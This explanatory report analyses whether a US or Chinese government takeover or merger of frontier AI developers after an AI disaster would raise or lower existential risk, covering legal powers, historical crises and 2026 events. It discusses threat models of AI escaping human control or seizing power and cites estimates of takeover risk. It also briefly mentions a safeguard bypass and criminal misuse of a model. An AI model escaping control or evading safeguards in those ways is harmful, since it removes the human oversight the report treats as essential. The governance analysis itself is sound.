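# Government takeover or merger of leading AI developers after an AI disaster, and its effect on existential risk

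## What a government takeover after an AI disaster would mean

A few companies, most of them American, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A government could take control of these companies by buying them, merging their work into one national project, or directing what they do while private investors keep the shares. Most writing about such a takeover discusses it in general terms or as a move in the competition with China. An accident or an attack could also prompt one, leaving much less time to plan.

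Suppose that a criminal group obtains a powerful AI model and uses it to break into the networks of several large American banks and power companies. Card payments fail in much of the country. Parts of the grid stay down for more than a week, and people die in hospitals and unheated homes. Investigators trace the attack to a model from one of the leading AI companies. Within a month, federal officials are stationed at the headquarters of every leading AI company, the companies need federal approval to train any large new model, and Congress is debating a bill to merge their research into a single programme. This scenario is invented, but its first step is plausible. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in its own safety framework, in its upcoming model Astra.

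Writers disagree about how such a reaction would affect the chance of a later, far worse catastrophe, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

### Disasters, developers and takeovers

An AI disaster is an event in which AI causes or enables large real-world harm that falls far short of human extinction. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has a similar but looser definition. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts harmful events by severity. Any actual harm, such as an injury or a disruption of critical infrastructure, makes an event an "AI incident", and a death makes it a serious incident. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The harm can come from the development, use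 or malfunction of an AI system, so the cause could be a criminal attack using AI or a system that escapes its operators' control.

The blackout above would meet this test. A much smaller event would too, because the OECD definition allows a disaster to be local and brief. A local disaster might do little to change the relationship between a government and its AI companies. The definition excludes near misses, which the OECD calls hazards, but governments sometimes act on hazards too. In 2026, the United States temporarily restricted access to an Anthropic model because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards.

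Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Under this definition, a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A government takeover of AI developers could therefore prevent one kind of existential catastrophe and cause another.

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In the United States, the leading ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nationalization means that a state takes ownership of a private company or its assets. Consolidation means that several developers, or their computing power and staff, are merged into fewer projects. Either can happen without the other. A state could buy three developers and leave them competing, or it could combine the work of three private companies into one project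 without buying any shares. "Takeover" is broader and covers any arrangement that gives a government the final say over whether the leading models are trained and what happens to them afterwards.

### Control without ownership

Public debate tends to focus on ownership. In October 2026, for example, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for government ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), however, predicted that the US government would gradually tighten its control over AI companies as its national-security worries grew, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. The paper called this process soft nationalization and listed thirteen sets of measures through which it could happen, each ranging from mild to drastic.

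The mildest form of government control leaves every decision to the developer but requires it to report large training runs and security incidents and to admit inspectors, perhaps with an official permanently on site, as at American nuclear plants. Under stricter control, the developer needs permission to start a training run above a certain size, release a model for certain uses, or take on certain customers. An official who can refuse a release already has one of the main powers of an owner.

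The government could also use computing power to take control, by registering advanced chips, capping the number that any one project may use, deciding who receives them, or taking over the largest data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project which monopolized the necessary computing resources would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else, without nationalizing anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips first to one US-led partnership of governments and companies. Private developers would remain legally free to train what they liked, but the number of frontier projects would still fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

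The most intrusive measures give the government a role in running or owning the company. The government might demand seats on the board, approve the choice of chief executive, or hold a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions. It might buy a minority stake, then a majority, then the whole company. Cheng and Katzke's list also includes a single national agency that absorbs the key teams of the leading developers, which would be the fullest form of consolidation.

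Owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, so these measures can't be ranked on a single scale. A government that owns a fifth of a company's shares but has no say over training has less control than one that owns nothing but allocates the chips. Cheng and Katzke drew the same distinction in reply to a reader's comment, and added that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

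Estimates of how likely a takeover is depend heavily on this distinction. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy about the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model. A project would not qualify if the president received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but left the company to deploy the result. Assuming that the system first appears in the United States by 2035, participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance on average, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. About three-quarters of that 34% came from arrangements that do not require the state to own the developer: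 a consortium of several laboratories (14%), a single private contractor (9%), and legal compulsion of a private company (3%). The rest was split evenly between a government laboratory and the nationalization of a company partway through the work, at 4% each.

None of these figures is conditional on a disaster. The same is true of a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of a US AI company by the end of 2028 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025).

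A disaster would test the weakest part of Cheng and Katzke's prediction. They doubted full nationalization because the United States could lose its technological lead, companies worth more than a trillion dollars would fight it in court and in Congress, and milder measures would probably be enough. The reader they were answering had objected that these obstacles seem decisive only while the government regards AI as an ordinary technology, and that a sufficiently frightened government would find a way past them. Cheng and Katzke replied that alarm would more likely build over two to five years, leaving time to try the milder measures first. A month of blackouts could shorten those years to weeks. But urgency also supports their prediction, because the government can issue an emergency order faster than it can complete a trillion-dollar purchase. In their one scenario where the government buys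 a company outright, the target is a single biotechnology start-up whose AI has made terrible bioweapons easy to design, and the rest of the industry stays private.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a similar path. The state first gains insight into the companies' work, then the power to approve or block it, and then a direct role in running the companies. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if the government finds these steps inadequate or a crisis occurs. On this view, the government may skip some stages after a disaster, but the most likely first result is still government control of private companies.

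### Measuring the effect on risk

To judge what a takeover does to existential risk, one has to compare two futures that begin with the same disaster. In one the government takes over the frontier developers, and in the other it does not. The disaster's effect through this channel is the chance that it leads to a takeover, multiplied by the difference between the later risk with a takeover and the later risk without one:

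effect = chance of takeover × (later risk with takeover − later risk without it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster has a 30% chance of leading to a takeover and that the later existential risk without a takeover is 10%. If a takeover lowered that risk to 8%, the effect would be 0.3 × (8 − 10), or minus 0.6 percentage points. If a takeover raised it to 13%, the effect would be 0.3 × (13 − 10), or plus 0.9 points.

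The 30% should include only takeovers that the disaster causes. If the government had a 10% chance of taking over anyway, the disaster adds 20 points, and the two results shrink to minus 0.4 and plus 0.6. The disaster would also have effects that don't depend on a takeover, such as public alarm or new safety laws. Those could matter more than the takeover, but they should be calculated separately.

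The later risk with a takeover is also an average over many possible takeovers. If the 8% version and the 13% version are equally likely, the average is 10.5% and the effect is plus 0.15 points, which is close to zero even though the two versions are five points apart. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about merging Western work towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work). It argues that the gap between good and bad versions of a centralized project, or of a world with several projects, matters much more than the choice between one project and several.

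A takeover could lower the figure from 10% to 8% in several ways. With only one project in the country, its managers would have no domestic rival to beat and less reason to cut safety work. Government-grade security could make the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, harder to steal. A single authority could also order a stop when a model behaved dangerously, whereas several competing companies would have to agree to stop together.

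Other consequences could raise the figure towards 13%. A military or intelligence agency might run the project and put strategic advantage ahead of caution. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants gave a 46% chance that such an agency would be in charge if a government-led project built the system. Secrecy could stop researchers from warning one another about failures. The project would face less external scrutiny, because the rival companies with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes would be gone. China might treat the takeover as a mobilization and speed up its own work. The few people in charge of the only such project could gain power that nobody else could check, perhaps permanently.

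Some of these opposing effects have a common cause. A merger removes a rival, which could reduce the pressure on the other developers to rush but also make it less likely that any cheating by them is caught.

### What the alternative is

The 10% in the example depends on an assumption about what happens if the government does not take over. The following numbers, also invented, keep the risk under a takeover at 8% and change only the alternative. If the alternative is an unregulated private race, with a risk of 10%, the takeover lowers the risk. If it is private companies under strict regulation, at 6%, the takeover raises the risk, and the disaster's effect becomes plus 0.6 percentage points. If it is an international halt to frontier training, at 3%, the disaster's effect is plus 1.5 points.

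Barnett and Scher (2025) make this kind of comparison without probabilities. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours such a halt. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rates four possible courses of action on four dangers: AI systems escaping human control, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the locking-in of a harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship.

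| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage between states | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project rates better than lightly regulated companies on misuse, worse on war and lock-in, and no better on loss of control. It rates worse than a halt on everything except misuse. These ratings are the authors' judgments, and they apply to a national project that races to establish American control over AI worldwide. A government that took over the developers to slow them down might rate better on loss of control.

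The table also omits private companies under strict regulation, the alternative that Forethought emphasizes. Regulators could restrain a race between companies, and competition can reward safety as well as speed when firms examine one another's systems or try to look more responsible than their rivals. If that worked, a merger would do less to reduce dangerous racing than it first appears.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) tentatively estimates the chance that AI systems seize control, one of the four dangers, at about 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. Plan A is a strong international agreement that buys ten years for safety work. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay that draws on his estimates, describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan B, which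 falls between the two, the US government secures one to three years of lead time and devotes it to safety. A takeover could be a way to carry out Plan B, but only if the government used the lead time for safety. Seizing the companies in order to move faster would bring little of the benefit.

A disaster changes what would happen without a takeover, as well as the odds of one. After weeks without power or working bank cards, voters and legislators would probably demand strict rules for AI companies even if nobody proposed a takeover, and some would demand a halt. An unregulated race, which makes a takeover look good by comparison, may therefore be the least likely alternative after a disaster.

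## The powers a government could use to take over or merge AI companies

No current US law lets the president nationalize an AI company by order. Existing laws do let the executive branch require companies to fill government orders first, ration scarce computing power, cut off foreign users, and buy shares with money Congress has provided. Together, these powers could give the government much of an owner's control within weeks of a disaster. Permanent ownership of the industry, or a legal monopoly on frontier training, would almost certainly require a new act of Congress.

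### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private production for national defence. Its main powers of compulsion are in Title I, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, divides them into two kinds. The milder kind is a priority order, which would require an AI developer to serve federal agencies before its other customers, but with the same model that everyone else buys. Agencies routinely use priority orders, which give the government no say over what a company trains next.

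The broader kind lets the president make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War. It has hardly used the allocation power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Commerce Department regulations allow three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for government work, a directive requires it to take or refrain from particular actions, and an allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use.

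With these orders, the government could impose the effective ban on private frontier training described earlier. After the blackout, for example, the Commerce Department could order the large cloud companies to reserve their biggest clusters of AI chips for one government-backed project, and cap the computing power any other customer may use for a single training run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, names the act as a possible legal basis for such a ban, but adds that its feasibility is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

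The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs in any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Advanced chips could pass the first test. The second is harder to pass, because a project that needs a tenth of the country's chips does not obviously justify limiting how everyone else uses the rest. A disaster would help the government's case, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. An order meant to prevent another attack on the power grid would therefore fit the statute better than one meant to win a commercial race.

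Lawyers also disagree about whether the government can demand a product that a company does not already make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended to grant this power. By default, the regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. Courts have also become sceptical when officials find vast powers in vague wording, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. Rozenshtein says the Supreme Court used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. An order to hand over an existing model would therefore be easier to defend than an order to retrain it. An order to retrain might also violate the developer's freedom of speech if judges regarded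 a model's training as an editorial choice.

A company that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties. It would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. But the government may not need to issue an order. Baker observes that the availability of such a power can be enough to bring a company to an agreement. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week, Lawfare reported.

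The act's original Title II also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the stopgap funding bill that the president signed in September, moved their expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. In early December, the act was days from lapsing unless Congress renewed it again. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, although they can arguably place new orders under some contracts that already carry a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress has renewed the act more than fifty times, and the last lapse, in the autumn of 2025, was short.

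A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 but let the president use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, when the Congressional Research Service published its summary. These limits would matter mostly before a disaster, because a president can declare a national emergency alone and would probably do so within hours of a nationwide blackout.

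### Emergency, export and secrecy powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down, lets the president freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest and forbid transactions involving it. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. If investigators traced the bank and grid attacks to a group overseas, the government could cut off that group and its backers. The act would give it far less power over an American-owned company whose own system had malfunctioned at home. Freezing property also does not transfer ownership, and the act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part.

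Export controls affect more of a developer's daily work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing listed technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. If the department listed the weights of the most capable models, a developer might need licences to run them in an overseas data centre or to let some of its own researchers work on them. A company that could not tell foreign users from American ones might have to withdraw a model from everybody. The department used these controls in June 2026 to impose the temporary restriction on Anthropic mentioned earlier. But export controls do not stop an American company from training a new model at home with American staff.

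Secrecy law leaves much AI research uncovered. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but AI developers keep many of their most valuable methods unpublished, so there is often no application to suppress. Classification rules cover information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, which normally excludes a company's independent research. If the company signs a classified contract, however, officials can decide which employees may see the work done under it and whether outsiders may examine it. The government could therefore gain control over research secrets more easily by becoming a developer's customer than by issuing secrecy orders.

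### Mergers and share purchases

The president has no general power to make private companies merge. Their boards have to agree, and usually their shareholders too. Antitrust law also forbids any merger that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of three leading AI developers very probably would. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could decline to challenge it, but state attorneys general and private parties could still sue.

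Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. AI developers could use such an agreement to pool computing power and safety research while remaining separate companies. They might welcome this after a disaster, because each would face lawsuits and public anger and none would want to slow down alone. The agreement could produce a good deal of consolidation before Congress voted on anything.

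Buying shares is legally simpler but expensive. The federal government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading AI companies, according to The Cairo Review. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion, more than three times the $30.4 billion in total Defense Production Act funding that the Pentagon requested for 2027. Most of that request is for things like munitions and minerals. Members of Congress also want conditions on such purchases. H.R. 7688 would set terms for stakes bought under the Defense Production Act, and a Senate defence panel wants an oversight board for the Pentagon's investments, Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

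A disaster could make it much cheaper for a government to acquire a stake in an AI developer. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years in technical work at a frontier developer, describes how a conflict with the government could lead to a rescue. Investors price in the risk of state intervention, so the developer struggles to raise money. It has already promised to buy computing power worth tens of billions of dollars. The government guarantees those debts to protect the cloud companies and the wider economy, and asks for board seats in return. The scenario begins with a dispute over military contracts, but lawsuits and cancelled contracts after a disaster could lead to the same result more quickly.

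### Limits set by the courts

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president could seize the mills only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gave him the power, and that neither did.

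Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, whether the president has it is uncertain and may depend on events. A president's power is weakest when acting against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already set other procedures for seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

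An order to seize OpenAI or Anthropic would face much the same objection. Congress created a power to requisition property in 1950 and let it lapse three years later. A narrower power survives in the law on military conscription. If a company fails to fill a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president may take over its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. This power probably would not cover a civilian AI project or a general halt to training. An order allocating computing power would have a stronger legal basis than a seizure, because it would at least be based on the text of a statute.

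However, *Youngstown* protects AI companies less than it protects steelmakers. Truman's government held the mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and then returned them. Officials who held an AI developer's systems for that long could copy the model weights and learn how the staff had trained them. A court could order them to delete the copies, but it would struggle to verify the deletion. Judges might also hesitate to suspend an emergency order while attacks continued, although the Supreme Court ruled against Truman during the Korean War.

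Even if a seizure were lawful, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation" for the private property it took, which courts usually set at market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, so model weights and training methods probably qualify. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), which concerned a laundry the government had requisitioned in wartime, the Court held that the government had to pay the owners for the lost value of their customer relationships as well as for the use of the plant.

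The duty to compensate owners would not necessarily delay a takeover, because owners can sue for payment afterwards. But it gives a government a reason to control developers through regulation rather than own them. Buying out several leading developers could cost trillions of dollars, while restricting what they train may cost the treasury nothing, because courts rarely treat a regulation as a taking if the owner keeps a valuable business. A disaster would weaken this incentive somewhat if it drove down the developers' market value before the government took them.

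### How Congress could create a monopoly

Congress could remove most of these statutory obstacles with a single law, though it would still have to pay compensation. The closest model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) in the country. The commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that produced this material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

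The law controlled knowledge as well as equipment. It banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It also classified data about bomb design and the production of fissionable material as "restricted data", even if a private scientist had produced the data without government help. The commission could release data it judged safe to publish. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran major plants, but as contractors on the commission's terms.

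An AI version of the 1946 act could give a federal commission ownership of every computing cluster above a certain size and every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Smaller systems would stay in private hands, as exempt research facilities did under the 1946 act. The law could also make new methods for training frontier models secret as soon as anyone discovered them, which would close the gap in today's classification rules. It would put the president in the strongest of Jackson's three positions, but it might still face a First Amendment challenge because it would restrict what private researchers could publish.

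The comparison with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 has an important weakness, because the government had already built and paid for almost the entire American nuclear industry through the wartime Manhattan Project. The act mostly moved that property from the Army to a civilian agency. Today's frontier AI developers belong to private investors, and the chips that train their models also run ordinary business software. Congress took almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima to pass the act, so in the first months after an AI disaster the president would probably have to rely on older laws. Any later statute might only confirm arrangements that officials had already improvised. Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 by allowing private companies to own reactors under licence.

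Two recent texts in Congress mention nationalization, but neither would authorize it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (*S. 2938*) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to propose forms of oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", as reproduced by congress.wiki. The energy secretary would also have to recommend a permanent federal framework within 360 days.

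The bill's testing rules would do more to prepare for a takeover than that clause would. Developers might have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, as FedScoop reported, and could not deploy an advanced system until they complied. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the minimum fine at $1 million for each day of violation. If the department already held the weights of the leading models when a disaster struck, it would not need to seize them. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which had not acted on it by June 2026. It will die when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

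Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the other text in March 2026. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that incorporates proposals from colleagues in both parties. The draft's reference to "potential nationalization" matches the Hawley-Blumenthal wording, so Blackburn probably took it from their bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a hostile review from April, when the draft had not yet been introduced as a bill, says that it would direct the Department of Energy to study nationalization. Both texts treat nationalization as an option to investigate in case of superintelligence, and their passages on it do not mention a disaster. They would still matter after a disaster if they had already left officials with a finished plan.

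### Staff, knowledge and data centres

A court order can transfer chips and files, but it cannot make researchers do their best work, and they can resign. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard notes that many leading researchers are already rich enough to ignore a pay rise. Much of what they know comes from experience and is not written down, such as which experiments to trust and why a promising training run failed. Meta hired senior researchers from its rivals with enormous pay packages but had still not caught up with the leading developers when jhallard was writing in 2026.

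In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a developer to remove a model's restrictions on military use. The staff comply, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, beginning with senior safety researchers, and the company has to reorganize their teams. Customers move to better products, so the company also loses usage data it needs to improve its next model. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

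The scenario is a thought experiment about one company that resists while its rivals stay free. A takeover after a disaster could go differently. If the government took control of every American frontier developer at once, unhappy researchers would have no domestic rival to join, though they could still retire or move abroad. If the aim were to add safeguards instead of removing them, the safety researchers who leave first in jhallard's account might be the most willing to stay. And if the government wanted to slow or stop frontier training, losing speed would not count as failure, so these obstacles would be much less serious than for a government that wanted to race.

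The obstacles to a takeover may also shrink with time. Developers are automating their own research, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. jhallard argues that a company dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would resemble an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing.

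Many researchers at American AI developers are foreigners on visas. If the US government required security clearances for frontier work, it would immediately exclude some of them, though it could grant exemptions or speed up visas for the people it wanted to keep. It would have less influence over offices abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its employees work under British law. American developers also run models in data centres in other countries, whose governments could refuse to cooperate with a seizure or make demands.

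A developer may not own the machines it depends on, either. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing power through contracts with cloud companies, so a government that took over either developer would acquire contracts and debts along with the models. Google DeepMind belongs to the company that owns its data centres and builds its models into search, email and phones, so separating it from Google would be slow and costly. Dependence on the cloud helps a government that wants control without ownership, because a few large companies operate most of the necessary machines and can see who is using them. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon alerted American officials to a possible weakness in an Anthropic model in 2026, and suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators.

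### China's means of control

The Chinese government would need to improvise much less. It can direct AI companies without changing who owns them, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Developers have to register or file their models with the authorities, and officials can use cybersecurity reviews and data rules to put pressure on a company. The Communist Party can send instructions through its own channels without a law or court order. The state also influences who gets computing power, because state-owned companies build data centres and public programmes buy and lease computing services.

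The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures under any of five conditions, one of which is a serious incident, such as a model enabling a major cyberattack or widespread unrest. It predicts that officials would begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models, tighter allocation of computing power and direct instructions to companies. They would turn to formal nationalization only if these measures failed, or if one company became both indispensable and unmanageable. A Chinese takeover after a disaster could therefore be hard to recognize from outside, because the company would keep its name and its private shareholders.

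Beijing also has economic reasons to avoid seizing AI developers. China's leading developers rely on commercial customers, open research networks, competition between cities, and young engineers who have other job offers. The Cairo Review points to official plans that promise better pay for technical talent, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. These plans show what worries Beijing, but not how much harm a seizure would do. A nationalized developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to the state's chips, a danger similar to the one jhallard describes in the United States.

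## When crises have led governments to take control

A government with the legal power to take over an industry may not use it. In three of four well-known crises outside AI, the state took over running or owning something that had been private. In the fourth, it tightened the rules and left the owners in place. During 2026, American officials responded to several AI scares by deciding who could use certain models and when companies could release them, but did not try to merge the developers or seize ownership of them. None of those scares resembled the blackout imagined earlier, so officials might respond differently after a real disaster.

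### Four earlier crises

| Crisis | Trigger | What the state did | Delay | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airport screening, 2001 | Hijackings that killed nearly 3,000 people | Replaced private screeners with federal employees | 10 weeks to pass the law, 14 months to finish | Still in place |
| AIG, a US insurer, 2008 | The company could not meet its obligations | Lent it $85 billion and took a 79.9% stake | Days | Just over 4 years |
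| TEPCO, a Japanese power company, 2011 | Meltdowns at its Fukushima plant | Bought a majority of the votes | 16 months | Still in place in 2025 |
| Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant, 1979 | A partial meltdown that released little radiation | Regulated the industry more strictly | Weeks to months | No takeover |

Before the September 11 attacks, American airlines paid private security firms to screen passengers. The firms paid screeners so little that annual turnover exceeded 100 percent at many large airports. After the attacks, the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make screening a federal job, and a new agency, the Transportation Security Administration, hired more than 50,000 screeners. The government gave the airlines grants and loan guarantees but did not buy them. The federal takeover of screening fixed a weakness that may not have caused the disaster, since the hijackers probably carried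 short knives that the rules then allowed on board.

AIG had promised to cover other financial firms' losses on mortgage investments, and by mid-September 2008 it could not pay. Its collapse would have passed those losses on to banks around the world. The Federal Reserve agreed to rescue AIG on September 16, and the Treasury had AIG's chief executive replaced. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt a day earlier. Officials said they had not rescued it partly because it had too little good collateral to borrow against. In October, the Treasury bought $125 billion of shares without ordinary voting rights in nine large banks, some of which did not want the money. Most of the nine repaid it within fifteen months. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had come under their regulator's control shortly before AIG's rescue and were still under its control in 2025.

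TEPCO supplied electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region. Japanese law made it liable without limit for damage from a nuclear accident, and the government declined to apply an exemption for exceptional natural disasters. Compensating more than 150,000 evacuees and dismantling the reactors would have bankrupted the company. The state first set up a fund to finance the compensation, then paid ¥1 trillion for control of TEPCO in July 2012.

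The owner of Three Mile Island also nearly went bankrupt. However, banks lent it money and it bought replacement electricity from neighbouring companies, so its customers kept their power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed every commercial reactor, stopped licensing new ones for nearly a year and stationed more inspectors at plants. Within nine months, the utilities founded their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect each plant and compare it with the best in the industry. The utilities had good reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have shut down all the plants.

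### Why some crises ended in a takeover

The US and Japanese governments took ownership of AIG and TEPCO by receiving shares in return for rescue money. Officials wanted AIG to pay its trading partners and TEPCO to keep supplying electricity. Neither government bought the company mainly to make it safer. The owner of Three Mile Island avoided a government takeover because private lenders kept it in business and other power stations could replace the plant's output.

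A frontier developer could become insolvent after a disaster, as in jhallard's rescue scenario. It is less clear whether customers could manage without its service. In June 2026, the government forced a leading model offline overnight, and customers fell back on older models or a rival's. One developer can probably still fail without causing banks and hospitals to fail too. A government would find it much harder to let several fail at once, and harder each year as more businesses depend on them.

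Congress took over airport screening because the public no longer trusted private security firms to do it, not because the firms needed rescuing. This was possible because new recruits could learn the job in weeks, whereas frontier AI research takes much longer to learn. A government might still take over simpler jobs around a developer in the same way, such as guarding data centres or checking customers' identities, while leaving the research to the company.

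The response also depended on which agency was ready to act. In 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator was weeks old, but Congress had just given it the power to run both companies, so it could take control in a weekend. In 1979, the nuclear regulator could stop any reactor, so it had less need to own one. For AI, the United States has agencies that can test models and an export-control office that can force them offline, but no agency that could run a frontier developer. That resembles nuclear power in 1979 more than mortgage finance in 2008, and makes strict regulation an easier first step than a takeover.

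Four hand-picked crises can't show how often disasters lead to takeovers. Governments also had no military motive in these cases, but would have a strong one with AI. No government wanted AIG's insurance contracts or TEPCO's reactors for its armed forces. The US military does want the best models, and a disaster that revealed how destructive a model could be would also demonstrate its military value.

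### The AI incidents of 2026

The first confrontation of 2026 between the US government and a frontier AI developer began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model (The Week, *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails*). PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported on February 27 that, after Anthropic held out, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and Hegseth had chosen the supply-chain-risk label, which could prevent military suppliers from working with the company.

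Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). In August, Lin held that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Another designation, under a different statute, was still before the Washington court (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Half a year after the ultimatum, the company was still independent and still in litigation. The dispute is also a reason to be wary of a government's motives for intervening, because this government was trying to remove a developer's restrictions rather than add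 any.

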